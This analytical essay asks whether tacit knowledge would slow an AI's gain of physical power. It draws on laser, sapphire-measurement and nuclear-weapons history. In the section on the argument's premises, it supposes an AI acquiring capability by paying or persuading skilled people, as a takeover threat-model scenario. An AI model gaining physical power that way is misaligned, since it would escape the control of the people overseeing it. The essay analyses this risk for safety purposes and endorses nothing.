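# Tacit knowledge as a limit on what AI can do in the physical world

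## Knowledge that is not written down, and the argument built on it

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put, or cannot put, into words, diagrams or formulas, and that they pass on mainly through contact and practice. The usual example is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to tip has to steer towards the side he is falling to, and the size of the correction can be calculated. At speed v and lean angle α, the lean holds steady on a curve of radius r = v²/(g tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At an easy pace of 4 metres a second, a lean of 5 degrees requires a curve with a radius of about 19 metres, and a slightly tighter curve brings the bicycle upright. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a child who memorised it would still fall off, so knowing it is almost no help in learning to ride.

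Codified knowledge, such as a recipe or a circuit diagram, is recorded in text, drawings, data or code so that others can copy it without its owner's help. Today's AI systems learn mostly from such records. Some people therefore argue that even a very intelligent AI would gain power over the physical world slowly, because much of the know-how behind engines, medicines and computer chips is missing from the records and the AI would have to learn it by practice.

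Tacit knowledge includes both know-how that nobody has written down and know-how that nobody could write down. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much of each there is.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising faces. Any description of a friend fits millions of strangers, yet we can tell the friend from all of them at a glance. His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) mentions that the British police kept a file of 550 slides of facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that the likeness still served only as one clue among others.

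Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness, focal and subsidiary. A batsman has focal awareness of the ball and subsidiary awareness of the bat, which he relies on without attending to it. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. Polanyi held that nobody can have both kinds of awareness of the same thing at once, so someone who turns full attention to the separate movements of a skill can no longer perform it. He granted that motion studies can identify some of those movements, which is useful in training, but a learner who has mastered each movement must still find the knack of putting them together. The teacher cannot tell him how, so he has to discover it by his own effort, as medical students do when they go from the textbook of symptoms to the bedside.

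The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction in 1949 between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated," he wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Philosophers called intellectualists reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. But a person can learn this by watching a swimmer and still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a special, practical way. Whether or not this answer saves the theory, the person watching still needs lessons to learn to swim.

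### What passes between people who work together

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, studied tacit knowledge by watching physicists try to copy one another's lasers and crystal measurements. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he listed five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by visiting one another's laboratories.

- Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back, or what a publication has no room for. A baker leaves one step out of the recipe she gives to a rival.
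- Mismatched salience arises when two people attend to different things. The baker always warms her flour in winter, it does not occur to her to say so, and her pupil does not know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge needs pointing, showing or touching. "Knead until the dough is elastic" means little to someone who has never felt dough at that stage.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without anyone's knowing that it matters. In the working-paper version of the same study, Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gave the varnish that Stradivarius passed on to his apprentices, whose importance, he wrote, had only just come to light.
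- Uncognised knowledge is what people do with no idea of how they do it, such as forming grammatical sentences in their native language.

The first two kinds could be written down now if the people who hold the knowledge were willing and knew what to include. Ostensive knowledge is hard to put into words, though an instrument can sometimes measure what a person would otherwise have to judge by feel. Unrecognised knowledge can be written down once the science has advanced enough to identify it. Only the last kind is disputed in principle, between those who expect a physical account of all human abilities and those who think that language and similar abilities are irreducibly social. Collins also described three ways that difficult procedures become routine. People may talk and visit each other until the know-how is widely shared, whether or not anyone can state it. Research may make the hidden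 steps explicit, or an engineer may build the whole procedure into a machine that anyone can switch on.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins classified tacit knowledge again, this time by why it is tacit. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's 2013 review of the book, describes weak, medium and strong kinds. Relational (weak) tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain, but they are keeping it secret or have not noticed that someone needs to be told. Somatic (medium) tacit knowledge lies in the trained body, as with walking or balancing on a bicycle. Collective (strong) tacit knowledge lies in the practices of a group. Riding in city traffic requires it because a cyclist has to know who gives way to whom and what a driver's glance means, and those conventions vary by place and change over time.

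Collins thinks that the first two kinds can be made explicit in principle and that the third cannot, "as far as we can foresee". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he said that this was not a prophecy and that somebody may one day explain the social scientifically. He also warned against assigning a single kind to each craft, since nearly every real skill mixes all three. He thinks machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

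Somatic knowledge matters for machines because part of what people cannot learn from instructions reflects human limits. Collins used the example of cycling on the Moon to show that human experience of a skill depends on how the human body happens to be built. Lunar gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so a bicycle there would topple about two and a half times more slowly, and the rider would have more time to think. A computer that reads a tilt sensor hundreds of times a second already has that time on Earth, and can steer by the same formula that is useless to the child.

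Collective knowledge is the more serious obstacle if Collins is right about it, but Taber doubts that he is. Taber argues that if people can pick up the cues to what a situation calls for, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. He also questions whether the weak kind should be called tacit at all, since a secret is explicit knowledge to its owner and unknown to everyone else. That is a fair objection to the term, but the records an AI learns from contain neither unpublished secrets nor skills that people can't put into words.

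### The economists' reply

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered what they called the skeptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge. Their central notion is the codebook, an agreed dictionary or set of standards that lets people read what others have recorded. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* sets out their categories. The first is knowledge that is already articulated, with its codebook in use. The second is knowledge that cannot be articulated, which they set aside as "not very interesting". The third is knowledge that people could articulate but have not. Some groups in this third category have no record, while others have one that members know so well they never open it. A visiting sociologist who sees nobody consult a manual then concludes that the knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues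 thought that many of the well-known studies had made this mistake.

They said that when knowledge has not been written down, the reason is usually the cost of doing so. Someone has to invent a vocabulary, settle disagreements over the right procedure and keep the record up to date, and this is not worth the money for a small team whose members can ask each other.

If they are right, the amount of tacit knowledge depends partly on wages and could shrink quickly. An AI that had read the forgotten manual would have what the visitor took for a craft secret. Cheap cameras and sensors, and software that interviews staff and drafts the procedure, would lower the cost of recording what is still unwritten.

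Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that the scheme blurs the distinction between knowing facts about the world and having a skill, that a body of knowledge can rarely be codified without losing something, and that codification is not always progress. Kimble reports Paul Duguid's objection that a codebook must either be self-explanatory or depend on another codebook, and so on without end. Ryle had used a similar regress to argue against the view that every intelligent act begins with consulting a truth. Kimble also describes how Xerox's early knowledge management efforts recorded the way the company thought the work should be done and missed the practices that later proved vital.

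Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The "codification debate" revisited*, described an impasse between the two sides and proposed to resolve it by separating the types of tacit knowledge, since some are easier to codify than others. That seems right. Cowan and colleagues showed that unwritten knowledge can sometimes be written down. But they did not measure the part that cannot be articulated, which they set aside, and its size is what we would most like to know for the question about AI.

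### The argument about AI

The MIT paper *tacit knowledge and future work debate* recounts how the labour economist David Autor brought Polanyi into the discussion of automation. The original argument was that engineers cannot write down the rules for a task when nobody can say what those rules are. Machine learning has weakened that argument considerably. Computers now recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, without anyone having stated the rule, because they learned from great numbers of photographs. A learning system needs examples, and there are billions for faces, but there may be hardly any for the feel of a polishing wheel or the way an experienced crew gets an unreliable production line back in order.

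So the present argument is about what an AI could find out, and how fast. It runs as follows.

1. Physical capability, such as the ability to make engines, chips or medicines, depends on know-how as well as on theory, money and materials.
2. Much of this know-how is absent from text and from the other records an AI can learn from.
3. Whoever lacks it can get it only through practice in the world, alone or beside someone who has it.
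4. Practice takes time that thinking cannot remove, because metal cools and cells grow at their own pace.
5. So intelligence alone does not bring physical power quickly.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is a claim about quantity, and its strength varies by trade. It weakens as people film or measure more processes and scan more old manuals.

The third premise claims more than it seems to, because it rules out every workaround. Collins noted that a scientist who cannot copy a difficult measurement may invent a different method or reinvent the old one. Reinventing the old method still takes practice, but a new method may take much less, and a machine with the know-how built in may take almost none. An AI could also pay or persuade skilled people to do the work. It would then not be relying on intelligence "alone", so the argument's conclusion would technically hold, but that would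 give little reassurance to anyone who had relied on the argument for safety.

The fourth premise is true, but it doesn't establish how much time is needed. Suppose mastering a process takes 100 trials, each requiring a day at the bench and a day of thought. An instantaneous thinker would finish in 100 days instead of 200. If it chose trials well enough to need only 20, it would finish in 20 days, and with ten benches, perhaps in two. The two-day figure assumes that no trial has to wait for another's result, which is a big assumption because choosing trials well usually means learning from the previous one. Some minimum time remains in every case, but whether it is two days or several years is an empirical question about each process.

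### A barrier or a delay

People use this argument to mean one of two things. The barrier reading is that a system with neither a human body nor a place in human groups can never acquire some of the know-how, however intelligent it is and however long it tries. The delay reading is that an AI can acquire all of it, but only after a period of practice, which intelligence can shorten but not eliminate.

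The view that tacit knowledge is a barrier would gain support if newcomers without access to skilled practitioners repeatedly failed to learn a skill despite ample money and decades of trying, or if robots stopped improving at manual work even as their makers added practice and data. Independent rediscovery is strong evidence against it. If outsiders clearly succeed using only documents and trial and error, that know-how was recoverable. Enough such cases across different trades would leave little of the barrier, except perhaps what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

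The delay reading predicts that outsiders will succeed, but late. They should succeed sooner if they hire experienced people or already know a related trade, but beyond some point, adding more talent should not shorten the delay. Permanent failure would count against this reading. So would immediate success, such as beginners matching experts as soon as an AI advises them, or a new factory running at full quality in its first week because it was well planned.

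Evidence of either sort is easy to misread. Collins pointed out that a laboratory may fail to repeat an experiment for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge, such as clumsy staff or a lack of the right equipment or specimens. A country that fails to build a jet engine may simply have run out of money. Successes can make tacit knowledge seem less important than it is, because an outsider who seems to have worked from documents alone may have had help from a hired veteran, or a machine tool with much of the know-how already built into it.

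## Copying a laser and repeating a crystal measurement

Much of the evidence that research papers leave out essential know-how goes back to a laser that British physicists tried to copy in the early 1970s. The transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, produces infrared light by passing an electric discharge through gas at ordinary air pressure. Laser builders wanted high pressure because it gives more power, but at high pressure a discharge tends to collapse into an arc, a narrow spark that leaves most of the gas unaffected. The TEA laser uses a pulse too short for an arc to build up. It also sends the discharge across the beam instead of along it, which keeps the gap small and the voltage manageable. *A wide bandwidth detection and display system* (Gibson, Kimmitt and colleagues, 1975) describes equipment for recording the pulses, which reached megawatts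 and lasted a few hundred nanoseconds.

A Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec ran the first TEA laser early in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He toured the laboratories, interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, the laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had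 exchanged staff with it. Collins counted twelve such links, four of which involved someone moving for a long stay.

Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two cases in which people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. Even after visiting a successful builder, many laboratories built a laser that did not work and had to telephone or go back.

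### What the circuit diagram left out

Collins gave the clearest example of a missing detail much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A TEA laser stores its energy in a large, heavy capacitor, which a wire connects to the upper electrode. Somebody working from the circuit diagram would probably stand the capacitor on the bench and run a long wire up to the electrode, and the laser would not work because the wire would have too much inductance. Somebody who had seen a working laser would instead build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

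Inductance is a circuit's opposition to a change in current, and a straight wire has roughly 1 microhenry of it per metre. A capacitor C that discharges through an inductance L delivers its main pulse in about π√(LC). For an illustrative capacitance of 0.02 microfarads, and ignoring the rest of the circuit, the pulse lasts about 0.2 microseconds with a 20-centimetre wire and about 0.44 microseconds with a one-metre wire. The builder who used the bench therefore more than doubled the time in which an arc could form. The circuit diagram was correct, but it showed only which parts to connect, not how long the wires should be.

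The inventors could not have supplied every such detail, because they did not know them all. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory told Collins that another group's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. He had spotted this from experience. One developer of an improved version had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

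Sometimes builders did not know that a detail was unimportant. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes at all. Another British group filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins thought that a conversation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

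*Building a TEA Laser* (Collins and Harrison, 1975) described a builder who had one working laser but struggled to make a second. Another British group told Collins that they had made what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. It failed, they could not explain why, and they gave up. These builders had a working laser to compare with, but they needed a way to tell which of its countless features mattered.

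The more the builders were hiding, the less the laser study supports the argument about tacit knowledge. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists who received visitors often answered every question but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. In 2021 Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information on how to build the laser, but in his 1974 paper he thought the early articles had been written to claim priority and little else. So the failures of people who relied on those articles don't show that a full and honest description would also have failed. People who succeeded after visits could have picked up withheld information as well as skill, so their success doesn't show that skill was what they had lacked.

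A fairer test was under way when Collins published, though he did not yet know the outcome. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs, machining instructions and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it. Its physicists began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins also accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that a British government laboratory and a French one had built the improved version no more than six months after the Canadians. He warned that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well, because nobody in it had learned the tricks as a student.

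### Twenty years of measurements that nobody repeated

The delay was much longer in Collins's other famous case, which concerned measurements of sapphire crystals. The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly it stops ringing after being struck. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration divided by the energy lost in each cycle. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high Q, because these vibrate in very narrow frequency bands and so add less noise to the signal. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷.

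At a frequency f, the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting size in a time Q/(πf). The crystals in question rang at around 40,000 cycles a second, so the Moscow value means a fall that takes about 53 minutes, and the best value elsewhere means one of less than 7. (Collins writes of ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he read Q as a number of seconds.)

To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Energy leaks into the thread, its clamp and the remaining air, so a poor set-up makes good sapphire look bad, and very few mistakes have the opposite effect.

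In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions on it without measuring a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece. After 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, he and the group measured a Q of more than 10⁸ in mid-June, and an American-grown crystal gave a similar result. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. By January 2000, *Investigation of mechanical loss factors of some candidate materials* (Rowan 2000) had reported a sapphire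 loss factor (1/Q) of 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to a Q of about 2.7 × 10⁸.

The table sets out what Checkhov did differently, with the kinds of knowledge from Collins's 2001 list.

| Part of the work | What Glasgow had before | What Checkhov did | Kind of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | About two and a half hours of pumping before each run | Pumped for half as long and kept the best vacuum for the final run | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
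| Length of thread | Lengths like those in a full-scale detector | Used the shortest possible, so that the thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal | Concealed, or mismatched salience |
| Clamp | Published descriptions of the principle | Made tiny adjustments, again and again | Ostensive |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Used fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for a final measurement | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |
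| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Used a trace of animal fat, or ran the thread over his nose or behind his ear | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognised |

Most of these differences take only a sentence to describe, once somebody knows they are worth describing. Some were already in print. A book by the Moscow group recommended pork fat and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. But a reader could easily assume the drawing was schematic, much as the laser builders assumed the circuit diagram did not indicate distances.

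The amount of grease was harder to put into words. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. While Collins was watching, a Glasgow experimenter got a disappointing reading and blamed it on too little grease, judging by the look of the band the thread had left on the crystal. Only some people's skin grease worked reliably, so the experimenters recorded in the laboratory notebook whose they had used.

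An editorial in Nature later retold the story as one about grease, but the Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of consistent runs, whereas Checkhov kept measuring for days, changing one thing slightly each time, before he believed it.

Collins did not think that any uncognised knowledge, the last kind on his list, had passed between the two groups, because they already shared the same broad scientific language. The sapphire case is therefore weak evidence about collective tacit knowledge, but it does show the delay that remains after a newcomer has everything else.

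### How much of the delay was tacit knowledge?

Twenty years is a misleading measure of the difficulty, because the Western laboratories were not trying for all of that time. Collins gives no count of the attempts before 1998. *Sapphire beamsplitters and test masses for advanced laser interferometer gravitational wave detectors* (Ju, Notcutt and colleagues, 1996) shows how a capable group could decide against copying. The group, most of them in Perth, knew that Braginsky had hung his crystals from fine tungsten or silk. But their experience with other detectors made them pessimistic about fibres, so they proposed hanging the sapphire from a thin strip of niobium. They also wrote that until recently nobody had known whether sapphire could be polished well enough for a mirror, so for much of the period there had been less reason to care about its Q.

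Distrust also mattered, because people who doubt a result stop trying sooner. A Moscow physicist told Collins that certain Western universities had indicated that they did not believe the results. Others suspected that Moscow had special crystals, since the early Russian work on sapphire had been for missile guidance, and the Russians did nothing to correct this. The 1998 visits convinced the Glasgow group that the Moscow measurements were real, and this conviction kept them going through months of failure. The 20 suspensions are weak evidence of missing skill, because the crystal itself was partly to blame.

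Groups could also succeed without visits. In July 1999, a month after Glasgow's success, an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had independently reproduced the Moscow results with a tungsten wire. Another option was to design equipment that avoided the problem. *High quality factor measured in fused silica* (Penn, Harry and colleagues, 2000) reports a Q of 57 million for a glass rod hung from a chain of weights designed to keep it from rubbing against its support. This was about twice the previous best for that material at room temperature.

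I would read these facts the same way if the Australian report turned out to be wrong, because the Glasgow group needed only about three weeks of shared work, spread over a year, to learn what it had failed to learn from published work.

 The know-how was a real obstacle, and a short one for anybody who had access to the people who held it.

### How the know-how became routine

Laser builders did not have to keep relearning the same lessons. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and a customer did not need to know anything about the length of the wires. One of the British laboratories had already bought a laser after failing to build its own. Maggs used what builders had learned by 1974 to build a steadier laser at Essex University for use in Edinburgh (*A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, 1976). The sapphire measurement took a similar course. Collins wrote in 2001 that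 it was heading towards a "turnkey" method, and the skill spread in the meantime. By 2016 physicists from Glasgow and Tokyo were studying the losses in the joints between pieces of sapphire (Haughian, Chen and colleagues, *Mechanical loss of a hydroxide catalysis bond between sapphire substrates*, 2016).

Collins suggested that experimenters could speed this up with little effort by reporting how hard a result had been to get and how hard it still was. In his invented example, a group needs 17 months and about 165 day-long runs to succeed the first time, and then about seven two-hour runs for each new sample. A reader who knew this would not give up after 20 failures. He thought scientific papers rarely include such figures because current conventions make them look like an admission of weakness.

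Psychologists who repeat each other's experiments have gone further in recording what they do. *Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that set out to repeat well-known studies in psychology and neighbouring fields. Many of the researchers expected to follow the original instructions step by step, but found they had to ask the original authors what the instructions meant. One praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors.

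Other gaps concerned how the experimenter behaved. A research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress. She learned by practising and by copying her supervisor, who also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants so they knew how it felt. Another researcher watched videos of earlier sessions and noticed how calm the experimenter was.

These teams now publish protocols, logbooks, data and code, and some add photographs of their materials. An AI that learns from records would find far more information in these than in the laser articles of 1970. But a manager who worked on several of the multi-laboratory projects still had to arrange video calls with the people who wrote new protocols so that his assistants could follow the instructions.

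Psychologists also lack the laser builders' simple test of success. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. But when a psychologist fails to repeat a result, they may have missed an unwritten part of the procedure, or they may have shown that the original effect was due to chance. Many of the teams that Brenninkmeijer and colleagues followed therefore agreed in advance on what would count as success. In one project across several laboratories, most sites met the agreed criteria but some did not, and the team still argued at length over whether to call the result a replication.

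## Building nuclear and biological weapons from documents

Unlike the laser builders, governments that set out to build nuclear weapons usually could not telephone or visit somebody who had already succeeded, though they had far more money and stronger reasons to keep trying. Their programmes are therefore a stricter test of what outsiders can do with documents, but the results are harder to interpret because a bomb also requires rare material and an industry to produce it.

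MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued from this history that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could in a qualified sense be uninvented. They accepted that written knowledge would survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But skills decay when nobody practises them, and they are lost when their owners die unless somebody younger has learned them. If every country stopped designing and making the weapons for about two generations, anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even if they had the old drawings. The longer version reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) compares this with flint knapping. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of Stone Age toolmakers, but it is hard to know whether they have instead invented a new one.

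### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

The physicists who founded the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, expected a small job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the bomb would be easy to make once the factories had produced the nuclear material. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn a colleague drew up a plan for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

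MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the difference to engineering that had looked simple in advance. For instance, the physicists had assumed they could buy one major component from the armed forces, but they ended up designing and testing most of it themselves. The laboratory also hired biologists, including an entomologist, because they were good at handling tiny samples.

Not all of the growth is evidence of tacit knowledge. Part of it came from a decision to process material at Los Alamos instead of near the reactors. The worst crisis, in 1944, forced the laboratory to abandon one of its designs because of a property of plutonium that nobody had yet measured, but that a later team could look up. MacKenzie and Spinardi also admitted that the physicists might have lacked only knowledge already in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. They doubted it, but noted that historians had not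 examined the records with this question in mind.

### Copying a bomb that already worked

The Soviet Union had about as good a set of documents for copying an atomic bomb as it could want. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and his colleagues were already developing their own bomb, but they decided that copying the American one would be safer. Although Stalin gave the project the highest priority, the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Officials questioned why Khariton needed as many as 70 people when he asked for them, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had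 not much reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, spread across the laboratory's divisions. They had left their papers behind, so they wrote a manual from memory, with considerable help from Fuchs, whose espionage had kept his memory fresh. They hoped to skip the laborious part of the work. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

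The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, which are approximate for China.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | What its designers had to go on | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Published physics | Nobody knew whether a bomb would work |
| Soviet | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy | An atomic industry to build in a country damaged by war |
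| British | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Returning staff and a manual written from memory | Less money, and government bodies that would not release skilled people |
| French | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Colleagues who had worked on nuclear materials in the war, but not on weapons | Political opposition at home |
| Chinese | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Soviet training in nuclear engineering, but little help with design | Soviet experts left in 1960 |

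These intervals do not measure how long the craft takes to learn, because every one of these countries also had to produce nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi said they could not tell how long the design would have taken alone. Building the industry to produce the material may account for most of the Soviet Union's four years. Repeated work is not always a sign of missing skill either. The British had to redo some experiments only because the numbers were still in New Mexico. They also departed from the American design partly by choice, because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

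After these deductions, there remain practical problems that the documents did not solve. The British veterans could list the components of the bomb and explain its principle, but often did not know how to make the parts. In 1948 the Soviet team brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because its scientists were amateurs at production. According to American officials, China much later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it.

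Yet each of these foreign programmes seems to have succeeded in its first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that this counts against a strong version of their view. If the essential knowledge had been available only from people who already had it, at least some of the outsiders should have failed. Their slowness suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme rather than stopping it.

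Developing the hydrogen bomb seems to have depended even less on knowledge that outsiders could not get by reading. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, and only France, at eight, took longer. By then each country had experienced weapon designers, and all but the Americans knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

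The clearest failures happened inside the United States. The government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) treats this as a striking example of how able people can fail when they have never built a weapon. It is a good example, but Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something different from what Los Alamos had done, so it is weaker evidence than if the team had failed while copying a proven design.

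### What the designers said about judgement

Nuclear weapons design is a strong test of whether a craft's know-how can be turned into text, because by the 1980s designers had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines to simulate an explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, who told them that the programs were not enough. The programs relied on approximations, and people had to know which of these to trust. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion was within 25% of it.

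Nuclear weapon designers called the knowledge missing from documents "judgement". A newcomer with a suitable physics degree needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working alongside older designers. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80. Another had tried to write a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Routine production also required judgement. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether it mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

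Many of these witnesses had an interest in stressing judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and one of their arguments was that only tests could keep their judgement sound. MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that the minority who favoured a ban described the work in the same way, and that even the computer specialists did not stand up for their programs. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on refined weapons with small margins for error. Some designers said that the physics of simpler weapons was "quite forgiving", so the ten-year apprenticeship is weak evidence about what a first bomb requires. The apprenticeship may also have taken so long partly because designers seldom saw test results.

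The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, and people at the laboratories came to rely more on calculations from their computer programs. One interviewee recalled that they began to "lose touch with reality". When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The designers still had their programs and drawings during the pause, but they had no regular experiments to correct their beliefs, and a faster computer would not have provided that correction.

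MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a permanent test ban to cause accidental uninvention of this kind as the last people with testing experience retired. Something similar happened in production, when American staff had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in some warheads. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) extends the idea to the "unmaking" of a whole weapons complex, which includes the loss of materials and institutions as well as the erosion of tacit knowledge.

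### A design from the library

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 the laboratory hired three physicists, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden, and asked them to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of how many countries would eventually have the bomb. The physicists had recently finished their doctorates and, according to the Nuclear Museum, had little or no experience of nuclear physics. Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that they also had computer support.

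The three participants worked part-time for three years, fewer than nine person-years in total, and submitted a design in 1967. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) summarises their account, in which they learned that their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On the face of it, this is strong evidence against the idea that design depends on long apprenticeship.

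The Livermore bomb-design exercise is weaker evidence that documents are enough than it looks, because the physicists did not run their own experiments. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) explains that when the team wanted a test, they wrote a detailed description of it, which an intermediary passed to anonymous weapons designers. The designers calculated the outcome and sent it back. A real newcomer would have had to build the apparatus, run the test and decide whether a bad result meant a bad idea or a badly run experiment. The Glasgow physicists lost months on that last decision in their work with sapphire. The Livermore team never had to make it, because experienced people reliably calculated the results for them.

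Nobody built the device either. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how, but a paper design cannot establish that. The British knew in 1947 what their bomb should look like, but hundreds of people then worked for years to find out how to make the parts. The public record doesn't allow a closer check because, the National Security Archive reports, government censors removed the official conclusions about whether the design was practicable and the whole list of what the team had read.

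The Nth Country experiment shows that able physicists can get the main ideas behind a nuclear weapon from a library, and that secrecy about those ideas offers little protection. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already accepted this. Their claim was mainly about the difficulty of turning the ideas into a weapon, and the Nth Country team did not have to build one.

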